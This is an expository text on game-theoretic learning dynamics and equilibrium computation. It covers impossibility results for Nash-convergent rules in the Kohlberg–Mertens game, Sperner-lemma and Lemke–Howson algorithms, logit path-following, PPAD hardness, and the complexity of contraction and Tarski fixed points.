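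Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities with which player 1 chooses the three actions, and y₁, y₂ and y₃ the same for player 2. Action 1 is always a best response. For player 1, it pays 2y₁ more than action 2 and y₃ more than action 3. The regrets are therefore

player 1: 2x₂y₁ + x₃y₃,  player 2: 2x₁y₂ + x₃y₃.

A profile is an equilibrium exactly when x₂y₁, x₁y₂ and x₃y₃ are all 0. These profiles form six line segments.

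| Side | Player 1 | Player 2 | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | action 1 | mixes 1 and 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | mixes 1 and 2 | action 3 | (1, 3) | (2, 3) |
| 3 | action 2 | mixes 3 and 2 | (2, 3) | (2, 2) |
| 4 | mixes 2 and 3 | action 2 | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| 5 | action 3 | mixes 2 and 1 | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |
| 6 | mixes 3 and 1 | action 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |

Each side begins where the previous one ends, and the last returns to (1, 1), so the equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional strategy space.

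### Why the loop cannot attract every start

A set is an attractor if all starts close enough to it approach it together, meaning that for any distance, however small, there is a number of rounds after which all of them are within that distance of the set. Suppose that a continuous update map F fixes every equilibrium of the Kohlberg–Mertens game and that the loop attracts the whole strategy space in this sense. Then after some number N of rounds, play from every start lies in a thin tube around the loop.

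*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives a short general proof that this is impossible. For a loop, the proof starts by sliding every point of the loop in a straight line towards the centre of the strategy space, which shrinks the loop to a single point. The loop never leaves the space, because the space is convex. Applying N rounds of F to every stage of this shrinking gives a continuous family of closed curves, all inside the tube. The family begins with the loop itself, because F does not move equilibria, and ends with a single point. But a loop that runs all the way round a tube cannot shrink to a point inside it, just as a rubber band running round the inside of a tyre cannot.

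The theorem predates this proof. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) states it using a Lyapunov function, a continuous function V on the strategy space that strictly falls along play at every profile that is not an equilibrium. The paper calls a rule Nash convergent if it keeps all equilibria fixed and has such a function that is also constant on each connected set of equilibria. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, V would have the same value on the whole loop, and this would be its minimum because V falls from every other profile. Away from the loop, V would fall by at least a fixed amount per round, so play from every starting profile would get close to the loop within a common number of rounds. Hence no rule is Nash convergent in this game, in discrete or continuous time.

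Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, had stated the theorem in terms of chain recurrence. A profile is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it when we allow small jumps between steps, however small we require the jumps to be. Fixed points and profiles on cycles are chain recurrent, but so are some profiles from which play settles elsewhere. For example, suppose every point inside a disc moves straight up, more slowly the closer it is to the edge, and every point on the edge stays fixed. Play from any point inside converges to a point on the edge. But that starting point is still chain recurrent, because tiny jumps can take play around the edge to the point directly below the start and back inside the disc, where it moves up to the start again. The paper proves that, in the Kohlberg–Mertens game, the set of chain recurrent profiles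 of a continuous rule never equals the set of equilibria.

### Approximate equilibria

The obstruction remains even if the aim is only an ε-equilibrium. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, the ε-equilibria form a thickened loop when ε is small. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, Milionis and colleagues computed that the hole in this loop closes somewhere between ε = 0.09 and ε = 0.12. The profile where both players choose each action with probability 1/3 has a regret of about 0.11 on this scale, so it lies in the hole until ε reaches that value. While the hole is open, no continuous rule can both keep all ε-equilibria fixed and have a Lyapunov function that is constant on the thickened loop.

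This version also covers games near the Kohlberg–Mertens game. If we change its 18 payoffs slightly, every equilibrium of the original game is still an ε-equilibrium of the new one, and every ε-equilibrium of the new game is an approximate equilibrium of the original with a slightly larger ε. The new game's set of ε-equilibria therefore contains the loop and still has the hole. The affected games have positive measure, so payoffs drawn at random have a positive chance of producing one.

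This more general result requires a stronger assumption, that the rule stops at every approximate equilibrium. Most of the nearby games have only isolated exact equilibria, and a rule can converge in all of those if it is allowed to keep moving through approximate equilibria until it reaches an exact one.

### Rules that escape the theorem

Milionis and colleagues write that in some games play must fail to converge to the equilibria from certain starting points. This is true under their definition of convergence, but play from every start can still converge to an equilibrium. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, let r be the larger of the two regrets, and let both players move a fraction r/2 of the way towards action 1 in each round. Because r is 0 only at an equilibrium, the rule stops at equilibria and nowhere else. Play moves along a straight line towards action 1, so it converges, and because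 the rule is continuous, the limit is an equilibrium.

The convergence is not uniform. Suppose both players choose action 1 with probability 0.01 and action 2 otherwise, so their strategies are close to the equilibrium (2, 2).

| Round | Probability of action 1 | Regret of each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.139 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.380 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.526 | 0.50 |

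Play leaves the neighbourhood of the equilibrium (2, 2), crosses a region of high regret and then approaches (1, 1). The probability of action 1 roughly doubles per round at first, so a start closer to (2, 2) takes longer, and no fixed number of rounds is enough for all starts. A Lyapunov function that falls along this path cannot have the same value at both ends.

Uniform convergence to all equilibria is a strong requirement even without a loop. Suppose a continuous rule for the coordination game keeps both pure equilibria fixed. After any number of rounds, it maps the strategy space to a connected set that contains both, so some starts must still be in between. The definition in the 2023 theorem allows this because it requires V to take equal values only within a connected set and lets V differ between separate equilibria.

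The Kohlberg–Mertens game is also degenerate. A two-player game is degenerate if some strategy that uses k actions has more than k pure best responses, and in this game action 2 alone has three. Random payoffs produce a degenerate game with probability 0. A nondegenerate game has a finite, odd number of isolated equilibria, and Milionis and colleagues show that every nondegenerate game has a Nash convergent rule. One such rule moves every profile straight towards a chosen equilibrium z, at a speed proportional to the sum of the players' regrets, with the distance to z as a Lyapunov function.

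If the update rule can be discontinuous, convergence is trivial even in degenerate games, since players can stay at any equilibrium and jump to a chosen one from everywhere else. A rule that jumps to a uniformly random profile in every round eventually reaches an ε-equilibrium. In matching pennies, about 1% of the square of mixed-strategy profiles consists of 0.1-equilibria, so this takes about 100 rounds on average. Milionis and colleagues point out that the time grows exponentially with the size of the game.

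Memory and changing step sizes do not help by themselves. Soleymani and colleagues' proof allows a different map in each round. It also lets players carry a memory, such as the previous profile, provided that the set of possible memories can shrink to a point and that each map leaves every equilibrium, paired with one fixed memory state, unchanged. Their theorem therefore covers extragradient and optimistic methods in games with a loop. It does not cover rules that converge to one selected equilibrium or rules that keep moving along the loop.

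The equilibria of a finite two-player zero-sum game cannot form a loop, because they form a convex set, which can always be shrunk to a point. Soleymani and colleagues found a loop in a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs, in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. The game's local equilibria, where no player gains to first order from a small change, consist of a six-sided loop and one separate point.

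### Brouwer's theorem and the loop

The fact that keeps the loop from attracting every start also proves Brouwer's theorem. Suppose a continuous map f from a disc to itself had no fixed point. Then we could send each x to the point where the ray from f(x) through x leaves the disc. This would be a continuous map that sends the whole disc to its edge in one step and keeps every edge point fixed. The tube argument with N = 1 rules out such a map, so f must have a fixed point.

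The same topological fact guarantees that every continuous update rule has a fixed point and prevents some sets of fixed points from attracting every starting point. These two consequences are compatible because Brouwer's theorem does not restrict the shape of the set of fixed points. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, the theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, and the equilibria form a loop.

The fixed-point index shows the same obstacle in another way. The indices of all fixed points add up to 1, so the loop has index 1 under any continuous rule whose only fixed points are the equilibria. But a set that attracts everything around it has an index equal to its Euler characteristic, which is 0 for a loop with six corners and six sides (6 − 6). Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin sketched an argument of this kind in 2012. Milionis and colleagues credit it as an inspiration but regard it as incomplete.

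The 2022 paper also proves that if the loop does attract all nearby starting points, the rule must have another fixed point that is not an equilibrium. The proof covers continuous-time rules that can also be run backwards.

### Rules that exist but are hard to compute

The topological theorem doesn't rule out convergence in most games, since players in a nondegenerate game can head for one of the equilibria. But someone must find that equilibrium first. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) ask whether any rule that converges in every game is also easy to compute. They call a rule locally tractable if the players can compute one step from any profile in time polynomial in the size of the game, even if the number of steps is exponential.

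The weakest definition of a Nash-convergent rule in the 2023 paper requires only that play from every start converges to an equilibrium. A rule is uniformly Nash-convergent if it also has a Lyapunov function. The paper's theorem also requires this function to be constant on each connected set of equilibria, so it does not exclude rules that meet only the weaker definitions.

They construct two families of uniformly Nash-convergent rules for nondegenerate games. In Type 1, every profile moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium. Type 2 uses all the equilibria, numbered in order along a direction in which no two are level. A wall across the strategy space passes through each even-numbered equilibrium, and each room between the walls contains one odd-numbered equilibrium. Play on a wall moves towards the equilibrium in that wall, and play in a room moves towards the equilibrium in that room.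 The direction of movement changes gradually near the walls, which keeps the rule continuous. The eighth-step update has this pattern in the coordination game when both drivers start with the same probability of keeping left. The wall is at 1/2, and play on either side of it moves towards 0 or 1.

A single step of a Type 1 rule is enough to find an equilibrium. In asymmetric matching pennies, suppose one step takes play from (0, 0) to (0.03, 0.02). The equilibrium must then lie on the line q = 2p/3. On this line, the payoff from heads exceeds the payoff from tails by 6q − 2 = 4p − 2 for player 1 and by 2 − 4p for player 2. Both players are indifferent at p = 1/2, so the equilibrium is (1/2, 1/3). Biggar and colleagues show that all equilibria on a given line can be found in polynomial time in any finite game. If Type 1 steps could also be computed in polynomial time, so could an equilibrium,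 and P would equal PPAD, the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium.

A Type 2 step could be used to tell whether a game has a unique equilibrium. If it does, there are no walls and every step points straight at the equilibrium, whereas with several equilibria the transitions bend the step's direction, so a step from a random profile almost never points at any of them. Deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, so locally tractable Type 2 rules would imply NP = RP, which complexity theorists do not expect.

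These results concern two particular constructions, but Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the difficulty is general. Their Impossibility Conjecture states that if a locally tractable Nash-convergent rule exists for every game, then P = PPAD. The known hardness of finding equilibria does not settle the conjecture, because a rule whose steps are easy to compute might take exponentially many of them.

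A weaker theorem applies to rules that come with a Lyapunov function. If players could compute both the step and the function's value in polynomial time for every game, PPAD would equal CLS, a class that researchers believe is smaller. A computable function that improves at every step would turn the search for an equilibrium into a local search problem, and researchers don't think every problem in PPAD can be stated that way. The theorem doesn't cover rules whose Lyapunov function is hard to compute.

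Biggar and colleagues also explain why the full conjecture may be hard to prove. Their proofs for the two families use an algorithm that queries the rule's step at a few profiles and extracts information about the equilibria from the answers. They show that this method cannot work for Nash-convergent rules in general, unless P = PPAD. An adversary can answer each query with a tiny step in the direction of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. The algorithm could have computed these steps from the payoffs alone, so the answers give it no new information. After the last query, the adversary can still construct a Nash-convergent rule that agrees with every answer. The rule takes the tiny steps at the queried profiles, jumps straight to an equilibrium from almost everywhere else, and blends the two in very small balls around the queried profiles.

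Writing down the adversary's rule requires knowing the equilibrium, so as far as anyone knows the rule is not locally tractable, and it is not a counterexample to the conjecture. A proof of the conjecture would have to do more than query a few steps and make some other use of the assumption that the steps are easy to compute.

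## Computing a fixed point without repeating the update

Players who keep updating in matching pennies may circle the equilibrium forever, but a computer given the payoffs can evaluate the update map at any profile and use the results to narrow the search for a fixed point. For example, repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 finds the fixed point of 1 − x², even though the iterates move away from it. Sperner's lemma makes a similar search possible in higher dimensions.

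### Sperner's lemma on a small triangle

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors use the same mixed strategy (x₁, x₂, x₃), and in each round both move the probability on each action to the action that beats it. The update is f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₃, x₁, x₂). From pure rock, play goes to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Play returns to its starting strategy every three rounds unless it starts at the equilibrium (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where it stays.

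The strategy triangle has pure rock at the bottom left, pure paper at the bottom right and pure scissors at the top. To find the fixed point, we divide each side into four equal parts and split the triangle into small triangles. As in the proof of Brouwer's theorem, we label every corner of the small triangles with the number of a coordinate that f lowers there, choosing the smallest number if there are several.

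```
            3
          3   2
        3   3   2
      1   1   2   2
    1   1   1   1   2
```

A door is an edge between a corner labelled 1 and a corner labelled 2. A small triangle with the labels 1, 2 and 3 has one door. A triangle with the labels 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2 has two, and every other triangle has none. The bottom side of the large triangle has a single door, at its right end. A walk that enters there passes through two triangles labelled 1, 2, 2 and two labelled 1, 1, 2, always leaving by the other door. It stops at a triangle labelled 1, 2, 3, which has no other door. The corners of this triangle are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), and its centre is the equilibrium. The walk needs the labels of only seven of the fifteen corners.

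The same walk proves the lemma. Only the bottom side of the large triangle can have doors, because each of the other sides lacks label 1 or label 2. The labels along the bottom start at 1 and end at 2, so they change an odd number of times, and each change is a door. A walk that enters from the bottom either leaves through another bottom door or ends in a fully labelled triangle. Each walk that leaves uses two bottom doors, so an odd number of walks end inside. Any other fully labelled triangles are joined in pairs by walks that never touch the bottom, so the total is odd.

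### Scarf's method

Herbert Scarf turned this idea into an algorithm for approximate fixed points in 1967. His algorithm used sets of grid points, and Harold Kuhn gave a version with small simplices the following year. For a player with m actions, each small simplex has m corners, and a door is a face whose corners have the labels 1 to m − 1.

If the bottom has several doors, a walk that enters through one might leave through another. Adding a row of corners below the bottom side, labelled 1 at the left end and 2 everywhere else, prevents this. The new row has only one door to the outside, and the strip it creates contains no 3, so a walk that starts at that door must end in a fully labelled triangle of the original grid.

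The walk never visits a triangle twice, because each triangle has at most two doors and the first triangle to be revisited would need a third. The method therefore works even where iteration cycles. At each step, the walk uses the labels to choose the next triangle instead of moving to where f sends the current point.

Every point of a fully labelled simplex is an approximate fixed point. Let δ be the largest difference in any coordinate between two points of the simplex, and suppose f multiplies such differences by at most L. Each coordinate falls under f at some corner, so no coordinate rises by more than (L + 1)δ anywhere in the simplex. The changes add up to 0, so no coordinate falls by more than m − 1 times that amount. In the example L = 1, so with δ = 0.01, f changes no coordinate by more than 0.04 at any point of such a simplex.

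The computing time depends on the length of the walk. A grid with 100 divisions per side has 10,000 small triangles, and the number grows exponentially with the number of actions. Orin Merrill's 1972 method saves work by solving a coarse grid first, then restarting on a finer one near the answer it found.

### Lemke and Howson's method for two players

With two players, a similar path leads to an exact equilibrium, in which every action is either unused or a best response. Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson's 1964 method keeps this condition true for every action but one, changing one player's mixture at a time until it holds for the last action too.

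Take asymmetric matching pennies, where player 1 earns 3 instead of 1 when both choose heads, and let player 1's heads be the exception.

1. Player 1 starts with heads, and player 2 responds with tails. Heads is now a bad choice for player 1.
2. Player 1 shifts probability from heads to tails, but only until player 2 becomes indifferent, at p = 1/2.
3. Player 2 shifts probability from tails to heads until player 1 becomes indifferent, at q = 1/3. Heads is now a best response too, so (1/2, 1/3) is an equilibrium.

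Players who repeat best responses jump past both points of indifference and cycle. The Lemke–Howson method stops at each one and lets the other player move. In a nondegenerate game, each corner along its path has only one way forward and one way back, so the path cannot return to an earlier point. Since there are finitely many corners, the path must end at an equilibrium. In 2004, Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel found games in which the path is exponentially long, whichever action the method allows to be played without being a best response.

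With three or more players, the indifference conditions are no longer linear, and the path becomes a curve. *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026) traces the work from Lemke and Howson, through Joachim Rosenmüller's and Robert Wilson's extensions to more players, to recent methods that follow smooth paths.

### Following the logit equilibria

One smooth path consists of logit equilibria, the fixed points of the logit map. At λ = 0, every game has exactly one logit equilibrium, in which each player chooses all actions with equal probability. Gambit, a free software package for game theory, starts there and follows the logit equilibrium as λ grows. It repeatedly takes a short step along the path's tangent, then corrects the error.

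The correction is where this method differs from iteration. Let F be the logit map at the new λ, J its Jacobian at the current profile x, and Δ the change to make. Newton's method solves

(I − J) Δ = F(x) − x,

while repeating the update simply sets Δ = F(x) − x. Newton's method allows for the fact that each player's response will shift as the others move. In asymmetric matching pennies, the logit equilibrium at λ = 1 is about (0.6, 0.4). The table starts there and looks for the one at λ = 2.

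| Step | Repeating the logit map | Newton's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.600, 0.400) |
| 1 | (0.690, 0.310) | (0.574, 0.355) |
| 2 | (0.431, 0.179) | (0.573, 0.358) |
| 3 | (0.136, 0.635) | (0.573, 0.358) |

Iteration converges near a fixed point only if every eigenvalue of J is below 1 in absolute value. Newton's method only needs I − J to be invertible, meaning no eigenvalue equals 1. In this game the eigenvalues are iω and −iω, so the determinant of I − J is 1 + ω², which is never 0, however large λ becomes.

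An eigenvalue of 1 can occur where the path turns back and λ has to fall for a while. Gambit therefore measures its steps along the path, not by the change in λ. Its documentation shows a run on an example by Reinhard Selten, with three actions for one player and two for the other. The first step raises λ by 0.023 and the last by about 98,000, because by then the strategies have almost stopped changing.

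Iterating at a chosen value of λ can find a logit equilibrium when λ is small, although Turocy (2016) calls the method simply wrong in *Doing statistical game theory*, a tutorial on fitting logit equilibria to experiments. Turocy fits λ = 1.85 to the first 16 rounds of an experiment with another version of asymmetric matching pennies. The eigenvalues at that equilibrium have size 0.77, so iteration from nearby would converge to it. For rounds 33 to 48, the estimate is λ = 3.31 and the eigenvalues have size 1.30, so iteration would move away from the equilibrium.

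Path-following also finds only one equilibrium, which need not be a good one. In the coordination game, the even mixture is a logit equilibrium for every λ, so the path stays there and ends at the equilibrium in which the drivers collide half the time. If both earn 1.1 instead of 1 for keeping left, the path leads to both keeping left. Turocy put the practical limit for estimating λ at about 100 strategies in total. Games with many successive moves quickly exceed this, because a strategy must specify a choice for every situation the player could face. Hou's method avoids listing the strategies by working with sequences of moves, whose number grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

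### What "approximate" means

These methods usually stop at a profile that is not exactly an equilibrium. Three common measures of the error are the residual ‖F(x) − x‖ (how far the update would move the profile), the players' largest regret, and the distance to the nearest equilibrium.

A small residual does not imply a small distance to a fixed point, as the slow map x → x + 0.001(1 − x) showed. In a game, both the residual and the regret can be small when a strategy is far from equilibrium. Suppose a player has two actions, and A always pays 0.001 more than B. If w is the probability of B, Nash's map is w → w/(1 + 0.001w), and its only fixed point is w = 0. At w = 1, the map changes w by about 0.001 and the regret is 0.001, but the distance to the equilibrium is 1.

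For a contraction, the residual bounds the distance to the fixed point, as in the error bound based on the last step. Without contraction, there may be no such bound. Daskalakis, Farina and Zhang (2026), in *Polynomial-time computation of ℓp-contraction fixed points for even p*, report that for maps that are only nonexpansive in the maximum norm, algorithms can always reach a small residual, but no finite number of evaluations guarantees a point near a true fixed point.

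The residual depends on the map as well as the profile. Damping with α = 0.01 makes it a hundred times smaller at the same profile. Near an equilibrium, Nash's map can have a residual of 0.0001 where the regret is 0.01. The logit map has a residual of 0 at a logit equilibrium, but in asymmetric matching pennies with λ = 0.5, the larger of the two players' regrets there is 0.30.

Regret is therefore the practical check on any program's output, because computing it requires only the payoffs and the profile, whatever method produced the profile. Computing the distance to an equilibrium requires already knowing the equilibrium. The distance may also mean little if the payoffs are uncertain. In the example, an error of 0.001 could make B as good as A, and every w would then be an equilibrium.

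Regret depends on the units of payoff, so Gambit expresses it as a fraction of the gap between the game's highest and lowest payoffs. By default, its path-following program stops when the maximum regret falls to 10⁻⁸.

### PPAD

Sperner walks and Lemke–Howson paths share a structure that computer scientists call End-of-Line. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) gives the definition. Two small circuits compute the successor and predecessor of any r-bit string. The strings form lines, one of which starts at the string of zeros, and the task is to find another end of a line. There are 2^r strings, so following the line may take exponentially many steps.

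Christos Papadimitriou introduced PPAD in 1994 as the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other problem in PPAD reduces to it. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in 2005 that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for four players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to two players in 2006. With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities may all be irrational, so the result is about finding ε-equilibria.

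Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem or proved that none exists. The Impossibility Conjecture goes further, because it concerns the computation needed for a single step of a convergent rule rather than for the whole search.

Rough approximations are easier to compute, up to a point. With all payoffs between 0 and 1, every profile is a 1-equilibrium, and the best known polynomial-time algorithm for two players reaches ε of about 0.31, according to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). For any fixed ε and number of players, an ε-equilibrium can be found in quasi-polynomial time, roughly N^(log N) for a game of size N. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that finding one in two-player games takes about that long for some small fixed ε, assuming that End-of-Line takes exponential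 time.

Deng and colleagues proved that, under the same assumption, for every ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium. From any game, they build a larger one in which the average payoff is close to 0 whatever the players do. But unless the players' strategies in the larger game reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original, the average player could earn close to 1 by switching strategies. So any profile with regret below ε reveals such an equilibrium.

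### Maps with and without structure

Another measure of difficulty is the number of evaluations needed when the map is a black box. The table shows what is known as of late 2026 for maps with d coordinates, ignoring constant factors. For monotone maps, n is the number of values each coordinate can take, and the goal is an exact fixed point. For the other maps, the goal is a residual of ε.

| Map | Evaluations | Computing time |
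|---|---|---|
| continuous, may stretch distances | (1/ε)^(d−1), for fixed d | PPAD-complete even for d = 2 |
| nonexpansive, Euclidean norm | d log(1/ε) | polynomial |
| nonexpansive, ℓp norm with even p | polynomial | polynomial (July 2026) |
| nonexpansive, maximum norm | d log(1/ε) | quasi-polynomial (October 2026) |
| contraction, ℓ1 norm | polynomial | (log 1/ε)^⌈d/2⌉ for fixed d |
| monotone | (log n)^Θ(log d), up to a factor 5^d | not polynomial, under cryptographic assumptions (November 2026) |

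The ℓp norm of a vector is the pth root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. For p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute values, for p = 2 it is the Euclidean length, and as p grows it approaches the maximum norm.

For general continuous maps, Michael Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved in 1989 that the number of evaluations needed to approximate a fixed point grows exponentially with the dimension d. Chen and Deng later found the exact growth rate, (1/ε)^(d − 1), which gives 10^18 evaluations for ten coordinates and ε = 0.01. These bounds do not apply directly to games, because they assume an algorithm can only evaluate the map, while in a game it can also read the payoff table. PPAD-completeness is evidence that even with the table, no algorithm can find an equilibrium of every game in polynomial time.

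### Contractions in different norms

Repeating a contraction with constant K takes on the order of log(1/ε)/(1 − K) evaluations, which is slow when K is very close to 1. This happens in games with many periods, where K can be the weight players give to the next period. If 1 − K is 10⁻¹² and ε is 10⁻⁶, iteration may need about 10¹³ evaluations.

*A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) describes an algorithm for contractions in the maximum norm that needs on the order of d log(1/ε) evaluations, or about 2,000 for 100 coordinates. The algorithm keeps track of the points that could still be the fixed point and evaluates the map at a balanced point, chosen so that any result rules out many of them. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a balanced point exists but gives no way to find it. The original algorithm found it by brute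 force. The 2026 paper shows that the balanced point is a fixed point of another nonexpansive map, so an older method can approximate it. The running time is still exponential in d.

*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) cuts the time to (log 1/ε)^O(log² d), which is quasi-polynomial. Its algorithm keeps the fixed point inside a cube. In each round, it decides for every coordinate which of the two opposite faces it can move inwards by an eighth of the cube's side without excluding the fixed point. About 104 rounds shrink the side to a millionth of its original length. To choose the faces, the algorithm solves problems with half as many coordinates. Each answer is reliable only when the fixed point is extremely close to a face, so the algorithm takes a weighted vote among many answers to get one that is reliable at the required distance.

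It is still unknown whether a fixed point can be computed in polynomial time for the maximum norm. If it can, then simple stochastic games can also be solved in polynomial time. Anne Condon posed that problem in 1992 for games in which two players and chance move a token around a graph. Some special cases have been solved. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, solve a related class in polynomial time when the number of chance positions is fixed.

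Daskalakis and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for ℓp norms with even p. Their method searches over functions that include the pth power of the distance to the fixed point, which for even p is a polynomial with few coefficients. For all ℓp norms, *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for ARRIVAL* (2026), a paper on whether a train that follows switching rules reaches its destination, cites a bound of order d²(log(1/ε) + log(1/(1 − K))) evaluations. Working out where to evaluate the map is again the bottleneck.

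### Monotone maps

Finding a pure equilibrium of a supermodular game is equivalent to finding a fixed point of a monotone map on a grid. If the grid has d coordinates with n possible values each, iterating from the lowest point takes at most d(n − 1) steps, which is about four million for four coordinates with a million values each.

Binary search takes fewer evaluations. It fixes the last coordinate at its middle value t and finds a fixed point z of the map in the remaining coordinates. If the map does not lower the last coordinate at (z, t), it sends every point above (z, t) to a point that is also above (z, t), so Tarski's theorem gives a fixed point there. Otherwise, there is a fixed point below (z, t). Either way, only half the values of the last coordinate remain to be searched. Applying the same search to every coordinate takes about (log₂ n)^d evaluations, or 160,000 in the example.

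Between 2020 and March 2026, researchers showed that the number of evaluations needed for two, three and four coordinates is on the order of (log n)², or about 400 in the example. For larger d, the upper bounds still had exponents proportional to d, while the lower bound stayed near (log n)². In October, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) closed most of this gap in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*. Their algorithm needs on the order of 5^d (log n)^⌈log₂ d⌉ evaluations, and they proved that the exponent must grow in proportion to log d. No algorithm can therefore solve the problem with a number of evaluations polynomial in d and log n, although such a number is enough for contractions in every ℓp norm. Later that month, Zólomy (2026) proved in *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ n)-Hard* that deterministic algorithms for six coordinates need on the order of (log n)³ evaluations,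 and that this many suffice.

These bounds left open whether an algorithm could do better by inspecting the formula or circuit that defines the map. In November, Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) showed in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* that this is unlikely. They encode a restricted form of End-of-Line, with a single line and a number that rises at every step along it, as a monotone map. Their proof simplifies one that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra discovered. Cryptographers have evidence that such lines can be hard to follow to the end, for example when each step squares a large number and keeps the remainder after division. Under the strongest of these assumptions, finding the fixed point takes quasi-polynomial time.

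Finding a fixed point of a monotone map is probably easier than finding an equilibrium of a general game. The problem is in CLS, a class that researchers believe is smaller than PPAD, so it is unlikely to be PPAD-complete.
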